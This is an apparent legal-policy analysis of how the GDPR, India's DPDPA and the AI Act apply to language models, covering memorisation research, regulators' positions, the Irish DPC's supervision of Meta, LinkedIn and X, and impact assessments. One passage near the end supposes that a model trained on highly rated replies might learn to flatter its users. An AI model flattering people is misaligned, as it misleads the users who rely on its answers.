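### Memorisation and extraction

A trained language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Training does not store a copy of each document, but for some passages the weights end up giving a very high probability to the exact original wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines this as memorisation. Extraction means getting the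 model to produce the memorised passage.

In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 word for word. People have also extracted text from commercial products by cruder means, such as the simple, repetitive prompts that made earlier versions of ChatGPT output training data.

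Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested how often models reproduce personal details. They collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly (about 66), and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model, while the rate for phone numbers stayed at or below 5%.

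A correct answer does not prove memorisation, though, because a model can sometimes work out a detail from the prompt. Anyone who knows a person's name and employer has a fair chance of guessing her work email address. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each personal detail already appeared in the prompt. Across 32 languages, the largest model they tested completed about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. By their measure, the prompts that produced a correct email address already contained about 90% of it on average, compared with 50% for the prompts that failed. Some of the phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When they excluded prompts with large overlaps, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

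*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends that researchers testing a model for memorisation also run the test on comparable text that was not in the training data, since the model cannot have memorised that text. If the model does equally well on both, the test has not detected memorisation.

Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints in this way, so their 13.6% may overstate what the models memorised. It may also overstate the practical danger, because someone who has the 80 tokens before an email address probably has the address too. But prompts of only ten tokens still produced partial matches. Both groups used fairly old and small models because they needed to know what was in the training data, which the makers of most modern models do not disclose. Their percentages therefore cannot be applied directly to B's frontier model.

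### Whether a model's weights are personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argues in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that model weights never contain personal data. Software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how such fragments tend to follow one another. The authority considers these relationships facts about language, with no targeted link to any particular Mia Müller. It contrasts them with an IP address or a vehicle identification number, whose function is to point to a device or a car and so to its user or owner.

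The authority does not think successful extraction changes this. A model might produce a true statement by coincidence, so an attacker would need the training data, as well as skill and time, to confirm where the statement came from. Researchers had reported an attack that cost only $200 in queries, but the authority objected that this figure excluded their expertise and the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results. It concluded that such attacks may take disproportionate effort, and may be illegal in Germany, in which case they would not count as realistic means of identifying anyone. Denmark's regulator had already taken a similar view, comparing AI models to statistical reports.

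Five months later, the EDPB rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the weights or obtain such data, intentionally or not, through queries. This standard applies to every data subject and takes account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

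Under the opinion, regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. But a model built to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, the developer must provide evidence of anonymity. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, how it trained the model and how well the model resisted known attacks. A model that anyone can use may need tougher testing than one available only to a firm's employees. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

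Hamburg's argument about tokens is unconvincing because it would apply to almost any way of storing text. A computer stores a letter as a string of bytes, and the letter is still personal data even though no single byte relates to anyone. In reply to a version of this objection, the authority points out that a key can restore all of an encrypted text, whereas nothing can restore a model's full training data. That is true, but the GDPR protects individual people, and the loss of most other documents does not help someone whose address the model reproduces.

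The argument about effort is stronger. It concerns evidence, which the EDPB's test can accommodate. If Pythia's results reflect memorisation and people could realistically obtain them, the model fails the test even if only a handful of people are identifiable. If the hints in the prompts explain nearly all such results, as Luo and colleagues found for their models, a developer can reasonably argue that the model is anonymous. A model's legal status could therefore depend on which experimental control a researcher used.

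The EDPB's 2026 draft moves towards the stricter method. It proposes checking whether a conclusion about someone still follows when her records are left out of the original data. If it does, the conclusion came from general knowledge rather than from her data. For a language model, this would mean training a second version without her records. That is hardly practical for a frontier model, though developers could test the method on smaller ones. The draft also allows a developer to show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

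Other authorities and lawyers disagree. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position. The law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether data counts as personal depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application.

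The dispute has large practical consequences. If the weights contain personal data, a person can ask B to erase her data from the model, although the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily do this with current techniques. A company that downloads an open model would also be processing strangers' data just by storing the model on a server. On Hamburg's view, data protection law does not apply to storing the model, and people's rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs.

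### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

Suppose a regulator finds that B had no legal ground for training its model on personal data. Under the EDPB's opinion, the effect on A depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, B's breach does not make A's use of it unlawful, and A's handling of its customers' data is judged separately.

If the model contains personal data, regulators should ask whether the deployer checked appropriately that the developer had trained it lawfully. The deployer should consider where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. Riskier uses call for a closer check. If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, the developer's unlawful training also counts when those interests are weighed against the interests of the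 people whose data were used, though the deployer can point to filters that stop the model from revealing the data. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the European Data Protection Board does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

Hamburg would not require A to check, because it holds the developer alone responsible for unlawful training. Even the check the EDPB expects is fairly undemanding where no authority has ruled against the model. It is unclear how well the EDPB's opinion fits A, because it discusses a company that has acquired a model and processes the data in it. That describes a firm running its own copy better than one that sends requests to B.

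A faces a more serious risk from an order against B. A regulator can require a developer to erase unlawfully processed data and, where proportionate, the whole training set or the model itself. If B had to erase the model, A's assistant would have no model to run on, even if A had acted carefully.

### Prompts and connected accounts

A prompt is usually personal data about the person who typed it, because the deployer can link it to her account. *EDPS v SRB* strengthens this conclusion for any prompt in which she gives an opinion. The Hamburg data protection authority agrees that data protection law covers what users put into a system, so the conclusion does not depend on whether model weights are personal data.

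A cannot avoid data protection law by replacing its customer's name with a code before it sends her request to B. B is A's processor, and under the EDPB's draft, whether data held by a processor are personal depends on the controller's perspective. Since A knows who the customer is, the data are personal for both companies. If B kept the coded prompts to train its own model, whether they were personal data for B would depend on B's ability to identify people. As in the SRB's case, A would still have to tell its customers that B receives the data.

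A connected mailbox contains personal data about people whom neither the deployer nor the customer knows. Suppose the customer asks her assistant to find a plumber's invoice, and during the search it opens a message forwarded by her cousin, in which one of the cousin's colleagues describes his own cancer treatment. The message is personal data about the colleague because it describes his health and carries his email address, and A processes it as soon as the assistant opens it.

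A therefore owes the colleague duties under the GDPR, including the stricter rules that Article 9 sets for health data. The DPDPA also covers the message, because its exclusion for public data does not apply to something he sent privately. The more widely an agent reads, the more people its deployer owes duties to, so data protection law constrains deployers of agents more than deployers of chatbots that see only what a user types.

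### Answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a real teacher at the local school, giving her full name. The chatbot replies with a short biography that includes the false claim that she lost her previous job for stealing.

The biography is personal data about her, even though the accusation is false, because its content concerns her and her name and workplace identify her. The EDPB's opinion recognises that a model can produce inaccurate personal data because it works by statistical inference. Hamburg concludes that a person about whom a chatbot gives incorrect information can demand correction from the organisation running it, though it is harder to say how a deployer would correct the model's future answers.

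The model could have generated the false story of the theft from patterns in stories about other people, without memorising anything about the teacher. The EDPB's anonymisation draft gives the example of the statement that green is a popular colour, from which someone might infer that a man called Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, even though the original statement is not. Similarly, an answer can be personal data even if the model's weights are anonymous, so a deployer that shows the weights are anonymous still owes duties for what its chatbot tells people.

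The DPDPA probably also covers the biography, since its definition of data includes representations of facts and opinions and does not require them to be true. Even if the model had learned about the teacher from her own blog, the exclusion for public data would not help the deployer, because she never published the accusation. An answer that accurately repeated her blog might fall within the exclusion.

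A dangerous answer may involve no personal data. Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a toxic gas from household products. The instructions describe substances and equipment, and name nobody. For a possible effect on someone to make information personal data, the EDPB's draft requires a concrete possibility that someone will treat an identifiable person differently as a result of processing information linked to that person. The best argument for treating the instructions as personal data is that they could affect someone, such as a neighbour who breathes the gas, but they have no such link to whoever happens to be nearby. For the same reason, a road map is not personal data about everyone a driver might hit.

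The deployer's record of the conversation is still personal data about the user, because it shows what she asked and received. The deployer must keep that record secure and, under the GDPR, give her a copy on request. Neither duty affects whether the chatbot should have given her the instructions.

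## Limits on using people's data to train and run AI systems

A company that holds records of its customers' conversations may want to reuse them, for example to train its next model or choose advertisements. The GDPR restricts this through two principles, purpose limitation and data minimisation, and by requiring a legal ground for every use. All three apply to both training and running a model, but with different results.

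### Purpose, quantity and legal ground

Under purpose limitation, a controller must specify why it is collecting personal data and may not later process the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) gives factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. If A's customer connects her mailbox so that the assistant can organise her week, A can use an email about a dinner to find a free evening. Searching the same email for signs that she will overpay for flowers serves a different purpose and is also unfair.

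Data minimisation limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires. An assistant looking for a plumber's invoice could search for the plumber's name and open only the messages that match, or load a year of correspondence into the model. The model might do better with the whole year, but the deployer would have to justify opening it. The principle is harder to apply to training, because a general-purpose model's purpose is so broad that its developer can describe almost any text as useful. In practice, the argument is about which sources and how many years of data the developer needs.

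Article 6 lists six legal grounds. The customer's contract with A covers what the assistant must read and write to carry out her requests. For her friend's emails, the realistic ground is legitimate interests, which A can probably rely on for a task as ordinary as moving a dinner if the assistant opens only the relevant messages and A does not keep them for long.

Moving a dinner does not require training a model, so the contract does not cover training. For that, a developer needs consent or, more usually, relies on legitimate interests, because it cannot ask permission from every person who appears in a scrape of the web. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the legality of relying on legitimate interests for training is disputed.

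### Testing the use of chats for training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sets out the parts of a legitimate-interests assessment in the glossary of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The controller identifies its interest, asks whether the processing is necessary for it, and balances it against the interests and rights of the people affected. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion, which the DPC requested, applies this test to AI models. It was the DPC's first such request, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*.

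If B sells the assistant directly and wants to train its next model on customers' conversations with it, B has to name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. Improving how the assistant handles appointments would qualify, even though B hopes to profit from the improvement. An interest in "future AI products" would be too vague.

B must then show that it could not reasonably achieve the same result less intrusively. It could train on conversations from volunteers, on invented ones, or on a sample with names removed by software. B would reply that volunteers are unrepresentative and that invented conversations lack the unusual requests on which the current model fails. These objections may justify using some real conversations, but they do not easily justify using all of them or keeping them for years.

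The balancing is the most contentious part. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, which counts against B. The setting also counts against B, because someone who asks for help with a letter is not thinking about training B's next model. The EDPB treats the user's reasonable expectations as relevant and does not accept that a privacy policy alone can create them. B can improve its position by removing identifiers, leaving out sensitive topics and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. B has to offer the opt-out before training, since developers cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished model.

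With clear notice, an easy opt-out and good filtering, B has a respectable case for training on what its customers type. Its case is much weaker for the emails the assistant fetches. The friend wrote to one person and does not know B is involved, so cannot opt out.

Legitimate interests are also not enough to justify processing special category data, such as information about someone's health, religion or sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing these data unless one of its own exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Even when no system is being trained, this causes difficulty. For example, no exception obviously fits when A's assistant opens the forwarded message about the colleague's cancer treatment. A could hardly ask for the colleague's consent beforehand, because it would have to read the message to learn that he exists.

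### Consent or a listed use in India

India's DPDPA has no balancing test. When A's customer types in her address so that the assistant can order groceries, A can rely on a listed use that covers data a person has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose. She did not provide the address for training, so B would need her consent to train on it.

Under section 6 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative action. "Unconditional" suggests that a deployer cannot withhold an AI assistant from users who refuse to let it train on their chats, though the Act does not spell this out. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the deployer must then stop processing the user's data within a reasonable time. But withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the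 deployer can argue that it may keep a model it has already trained.

The Indian rule is weaker than the European test in one way. Once a customer agrees, even with a hurried click, nobody has to weigh B's interests against hers, so her consent can permit training that would fail the European balancing test.

India is stricter, however, about the data of people who never deal with the company. The friend neither consented nor volunteered his emails to B, so B could train on them only if an exemption applied, such as the one for research. Read literally, the Act would also stop A from opening his emails to move the dinner. Ordinary email services have the same problem, so the Indian authorities will probably find a way to avoid this result, perhaps by treating the customer as the person in charge and her private correspondence as exempt. These provisions are not yet in force, and the authorities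 will not have to decide until they are.

### How the DPC supervises AI products before launch

The DPC applies the European limits to more large AI companies than any other regulator, because it is the lead authority for those with their European headquarters in Ireland. It does most of this work through what it calls supervision, a voluntary process in which a company presents its plans and documents before it starts processing data, and the DPC responds with questions and recommendations. A company can decline a recommendation, though the DPC may then use its formal powers. A formal inquiry is a separate procedure that examines a possible infringement and can end in a binding decision, with orders or a fine.

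The September 2026 report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) covers about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including language models, agents, recommender systems and facial recognition. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The DPC said that most of the engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that.

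Formal decisions by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) are rare compared with its supervision engagements. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 498 of which concerned multinational technology companies. That year the DPC issued four final decisions in large-scale inquiries, none of which was about training generative AI.

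Transparency was the most common issue. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), it accounted for 72% of the supervision function's "decisions", which presumably means recommendations, since supervision does not produce binding decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate. For instance, fraudsters who learn how a fraud detector works may be able to evade it. The DPC says a controller must inform people before the processing starts and cannot make up for failing to do so by telling them later. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or that describe features the person does not use.

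The other main concern was how companies used legitimate interests to justify training. LinkedIn's case shows what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can obtain. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it would start training generative models on European members' data in November. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), LinkedIn then agreed to use fewer types of data from a shorter period. It also strengthened the exclusion of members under 18, added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content, and explained the opt-out more clearly. These changes altered what went into the model. At the other extreme, Etsy's customer-support chatbot launched with a help-page link on its greeting screen and a clearer statement of how long Etsy keeps transcripts.

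### Meta's pause and X's court case

Meta wanted to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request, submitted new documents in February 2025 and went ahead in late May.

By then Meta had notified users in both years and given them a longer notice period. It had made the objection form easier to use and added it to its apps. Users could also keep all their published posts out of training by making them private. Meta de-identified and filtered the training data and added filters to the model's output. The DPC required a report on how well these safeguards worked, due after the first training run with European data.

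The DPC obtained a delay of about eleven months and a better way to object, but Meta still trained on public posts without asking for consent, and anyone who missed the notices was included by default. The DPC wrote in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" the training by either Meta or LinkedIn. In May 2025, however, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent injunction against Meta, taking the preliminary view that the company could rely on legitimate interests.

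X had already begun using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the country's High Court in August 2024. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September, when X made that commitment permanent. X did not have to withdraw Grok, and the court never decided whether legitimate interests could justify the training. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for training.

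The DPC later entered its work on AI for an international privacy award. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists 97 recommendations to companies and refers to obtaining "court orders to cease processing", although a press release it cites announced X's "agreement to suspend" the processing.

### Agents and private messages

On 4 December 2026 the DPC addressed products like A's assistant. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private message services. In the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC said it had secured "clear commitments" from those companies not to do so. It considers training on private communications incompatible with the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and non-users. Several companies had also committed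 not to train on special category data, and the DPC was still discussing this and other issues with them.

This fits the result of the balancing test above. The DPC gives particular weight to people like the friend, who probably do not know that an agent is reading their messages. But it applies its conclusion only to training. An agent may still open the friend's emails to carry out a task, and the DPC continues to assess other data protection issues that agents raise.

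The statement does not name the companies, so a customer cannot tell whether the maker of her assistant has given the commitment. The commitment binds only the companies that gave it. The DPC's view that such training breaks the law will influence other companies, but it appeared in a press statement, without the detailed reasoning of a formal decision, and a court could disagree.

Nearly all the evidence that supervision works comes from the DPC itself. Outsiders can confirm Meta's delay and the new notices, but they cannot easily check what LinkedIn's filters remove, and they cannot tell from the published totals what companies would have changed without the DPC. According to Arthur Cox's figures, the DPC started 57% of its engagements with the multinationals, which suggests that it does not merely wait for companies to volunteer.

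Even so, supervision probably prevents more harm than formal inquiries alone would. A regulator that issues four major decisions a year could not have dealt with 180 AI products through formal inquiries, and a decision that arrives after training is too late to keep someone's data out of the model. The drawback is that each company negotiates its own safeguards, so the exact legal limit stays unclear.

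### Snap's use of chats for advertising

A German court has set a stricter limit on advertising. Before people first use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, a pop-up describes how the company processes the data for advertising. Germany's main federation of consumer organisations sued over this in March 2024. *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the Regional Court of Cologne prohibited Snap from using personal data from My AI for advertising without a legal basis. The court also banned pre-ticked boxes for consent to advertising and stopped Snap from preselecting alcohol and gambling as ad topics for minors. Each breach could cost the company up to €250,000.

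Snap had described the processing in its pop-up, but under the ruling this notice did not give it a legal ground for the processing. A deployer that wants to fund a chatbot with targeted advertising therefore needs more than a disclosure, and probably needs real consent.

Unlike the DPC's commitments, the judgment is public and enforceable. But it came almost three years after the federation's first warning letter, and it prohibits only the practices shown in three screenshots the federation submitted. It concerns which advertisements people see and does not restrict My AI's answers. Rijo found no indication of whether Snap had appealed.

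### The Digital Omnibus and Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle the dispute over legitimate interests. Its Digital Omnibus would add an Article 88c confirming that a controller can rely on that ground when developing or operating an AI system or model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform". The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, likewise sees it as increasing legal certainty rather than reversing policy.

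The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for special category data. Anyone who collects text on a very large scale will unintentionally pick up some sensitive information, so a strict reading of Article 9 could make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, was sceptical at first. Its first compromise text, in February 2026, removed several of the Commission's other changes, including a new definition of personal data, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The second text, dated 15 April, explicitly rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

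Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, produced another revision in May. It narrowed the exception for sensitive data so that, in AI development, it would not cover data companies collect through prompts (Agence Europe, *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). Article 88c was still missing in June. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that what remained of the reforms had mostly moved into EDPB guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages of a law, which are not binding as its articles are.

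After Ireland took over the presidency in July, the article returned as Article 88bis in the agreed position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

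Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. But the privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both could be right, since a government can back one article and oppose the package. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its factions were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate a final text, so the existing rules still apply.

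Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb argues that it would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including the use of chats and social media posts from decades ago. It adds that the article's safeguards merely refer to duties companies already have, such as respecting a person's right to object. But Cornelißen and Rudl both describe Article 6 as still providing the legal ground. That ground includes the necessity and balancing tests, so on this reading they would still apply, and the article would mainly confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest.

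The narrower reading seems more likely to be correct, but noyb's worry is reasonable in practice, because a company whose balancing looked doubtful would certainly cite Article 88bis in its defence. The DPC's position on private messages would be an early test, since its objection depends on how seriously the training intrudes on people. The DPC could maintain that objection if Article 88bis leaves the balancing intact, but if noyb is right, companies could ask to be released from their commitments.

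### Effects on how a deployed model behaves

If B keeps private messages out of its training data, its next model cannot memorise the friend's emails and recite them to a stranger. Filters like Meta's can also stop a model from repeating personal details it has learned. Both measures affect the model's outputs, but only narrowly.

The limits on using data to run a model affect its conduct more directly than the limits on using data to train it. Data minimisation restricts how much of a mailbox an assistant may open. Purpose limitation prevents A from using what the assistant read in a medical letter to recommend products a week later. To comply, A has to restrict the assistant's search permissions and control what it remembers between tasks, which changes how the assistant acts.

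These limits do little to determine how the model treats its user. B could train a model on licensed books and on conversations from volunteers who all gave valid consent. If B rewarded the model for replies that the volunteers rated highly, the model might still learn to flatter people, even though B had respected every limit on the use of the volunteers' data. The model could also invent facts or give instructions for making a toxic gas.

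The DPC's review of ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flights or book a restaurant table, shows that these rules may affect little of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI informed the regulator of its plans in February 2025 and launched the product in July, after the DPC had examined the documents and asked for a demonstration of the safeguards. The changes described in the DPC's annual report all concern information for users: a revised help page, a link to it, and notices urging users to monitor the agent. OpenAI had also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before significant actions, such as completing a booking. This protects users from unwanted purchases far more than a help page does, but the DPC describes it as a feature of OpenAI's product, not as something it had to request.

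## Impact assessments under data protection law and AI law

The DPC's reviews of AI products before launch are voluntary, but the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it carries out its riskier plans. A DPIA is an analysis of the risks that the processing poses to people. India's DPDPA requires DPIAs from some companies, and the EU's AI Act has a similar document, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). One might expect a company that has to list the ways its product could hurt people to consider how its AI system behaves, as well as where it stores the data.

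### The DPIA under the GDPR

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technologies. A bank that lets software decide who gets a loan needs one, as does a hospital that handles health data on a large scale or a city that films its streets. National regulators publish lists of further cases.

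For processing that is on no list, 2017 guidelines from the EU's regulators give nine warning signs and recommend a DPIA in most cases where two are present. A's assistant has at least three, because it uses new technology, operates on a large scale, and reads private emails, which the guidelines give as an example of highly personal data. Organisations often use a short screening form to decide whether they need a DPIA, as in the *Data Protection Impact Assessment* that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) produced for Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot for workplaces.

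A DPIA must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects;
4. the measures the controller plans to take against those risks.

The controller must finish the DPIA before the processing starts and seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also ask data subjects or their representatives for their views. A needs B's help to describe what happens to an email inside B's service, and Article 28 requires B to provide that help.

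The controller must review the DPIA when the risk changes, and the risk of an AI product can change without the customer doing anything. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a practitioner's guide to Microsoft's office assistant, Anthropic has been one of Copilot's subcontractors since January 2026, and the data it processes fall outside Microsoft's commitment to keep customers' data in the EU. A DPIA that a school wrote in 2025 would not cover this change. A would also have to review its DPIA if it changed models or let the assistant make larger payments.

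Regulators read Article 36 as requiring a controller to consult them before it starts processing if the risk would still be high after safeguards. The article's awkward wording could also mean that a controller must consult them whenever the risk would be high without safeguards. Once consulted, regulators have eight weeks to give written advice, which they can extend by six, and they can use their other powers, including a ban on the processing.

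The controller rates the remaining risk itself, which weakens the duty to consult. If A writes "medium" instead of "high", it does not have to consult the regulator. The regulator can demand the DPIA later and disagree with the rating, and a company that skips a required DPIA or consultation can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But A does not have to publish the DPIA or file it anywhere.

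### India's yearly assessment

In India, only a Significant Data Fiduciary has to write a DPIA. This is a company or class of companies that the central government has designated by notification. DPDP Wiki's *Section 10*, a page on a reference site run by a compliance firm, reproduces the six factors the government must consider. Two concern individuals, namely the volume and sensitivity of the data and the risk to data principals' rights. The other four concern the state: India's sovereignty and integrity, electoral democracy, state security and public order. The government may add other factors. DPDP Wiki's *Significant Data Fiduciaries* (2026) points out that the Act sets no threshold of users or revenue, so a company cannot work out its own status.

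India had not designated anyone by late 2025, when the law firm MWE, in *India's new privacy law is here*, said it expected designations in 2026. In March 2026 officials were still discussing who would qualify. Gupta (2026), in *DPDP*, reported that ministries and government departments probably would not, and that large private platforms would face the stricter duties. Section 10, which contains both the power to designate and the duties that follow, takes effect on 13 May 2027. The ministry proposed bringing the deadline for designated companies forward to 13 November 2026, according to Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*. On 29 November, after that date had passed, Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*, still gave May 2027 as the date for full enforcement.

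Rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) requires a designated company to carry out a DPIA and an audit in every twelve-month period, counted from its designation. Whoever carries them out must send a report of the "significant observations" to the Data Protection Board, India's regulator. The rule also requires checks on algorithmic software.

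An outside body therefore receives something every year, which the GDPR does not require. But the Indian DPIA can come long after launch. A company designated on the first possible day could wait until May 2028 to finish its first DPIA, with its product in use throughout.

The rules also do not prescribe the form of the DPIA, the auditor's qualifications or a deadline for the report, as DPDP Wiki notes. It is unclear who writes the DPIA. The Act requires an independent auditor only for the audit, but Rule 13(2) refers to "the person" who carries out both. An auditor who does both might be checking her own work. If the company's staff write the DPIA instead, they can influence which observations count as significant.

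The Act requires less in a DPIA than European law does. The DPIA must describe data principals' rights and the purpose of the processing, then assess and manage the risk to those rights. The Act does not require a necessity test or mention "freedoms". It has its own chapter of rights, such as access, correction and erasure, and a court could well decide that the DPIA concerns only these. If A's assistant leaked the friend's emails, the leak would count as a security failure in the audit, but it would hardly affect the friend's rights under the Act, because he has so few.

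A company that neglects these duties risks a penalty of up to 150 crore rupees (about $18 million). By Mohan's figures, that is nearly three times the total India's central bank collected from 353 penalties in the 2025 financial year. The Board must first hold an inquiry and find the breach significant, and it can penalise a company for neglecting the duties but not for an alarming DPIA result. The Act lists the events that allow the Board to open an inquiry, including a data breach, a complaint and a reference from the government. A worrying DPIA is not on the list, so the Board might need the government to refer the case.

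The Board may also not be ready to read the reports. Kulasri (2025), in *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*, described it as operational as soon as the rules created it, with four members still to be appointed. Eight months later Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, called it "absent in fact", although courts were already referring litigants to it. Verma still questioned its readiness in November 2026. The Board has about seventeen months before the first DPIA is due, unless the government brings the dates forward.

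In 2026 the government issued an order under its power to "remove difficulties" in putting the Act into effect. The order clarifies the audit duties and the rules on consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Such orders cannot contradict the Act, as DPDP Wiki explains, and the power to make them lapses after three years. The order can therefore settle how an audit works, but it cannot exempt a designated company from the audit or the DPIA, because the Act requires both.

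This scheme leaves a gap in the two-company version of the assistant. A is the data fiduciary, but the government is unlikely to designate it if it is a startup. B is large enough to be designated, but it only processes the emails on A's behalf, and the DPIA duty applies to data fiduciaries. B might therefore have to assess its own chatbot every year while nobody has to assess the email assistant.

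### The FRIA under the AI Act

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, school admissions, welfare benefits and credit scoring. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do so for every use on the Act's high-risk list except critical infrastructure. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants therefore needs a FRIA, but a clothing retailer that uses AI to sort job applications does not, even though its system is also high-risk.

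In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people the use is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and how the deployer will respond if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must update the FRIA when any of this changes. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier FRIA or an assessment by the provider.

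A FRIA, unlike a DPIA, covers people even if the system processes no data about them. This makes little difference in typical cases such as credit scoring, because a bank cannot score an applicant without her data. Under Article 27(4), if the bank has already written a DPIA on the scoring tool, the FRIA only complements it, so the bank adds what is missing, such as the arrangements for human oversight.

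The deployer starts a FRIA from the information the provider supplies and the purpose the provider intended, and does not have to test the system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them for systemic risks. The deployer must send its results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, on a template from the Commission's AI Office, but it does not need permission to begin using the system. The AI Act's fines for deployers cover other duties, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

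Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, in a part of the Digital Omnibus separate from the GDPR amendments. A's assistant would not need a FRIA even then, because arranging dinners and buying flowers are not high-risk uses.

| | DPIA under the GDPR | DPIA under the DPDPA | FRIA under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The controller, before high-risk processing starts | A Significant Data Fiduciary, every year after designation | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems, before first use |
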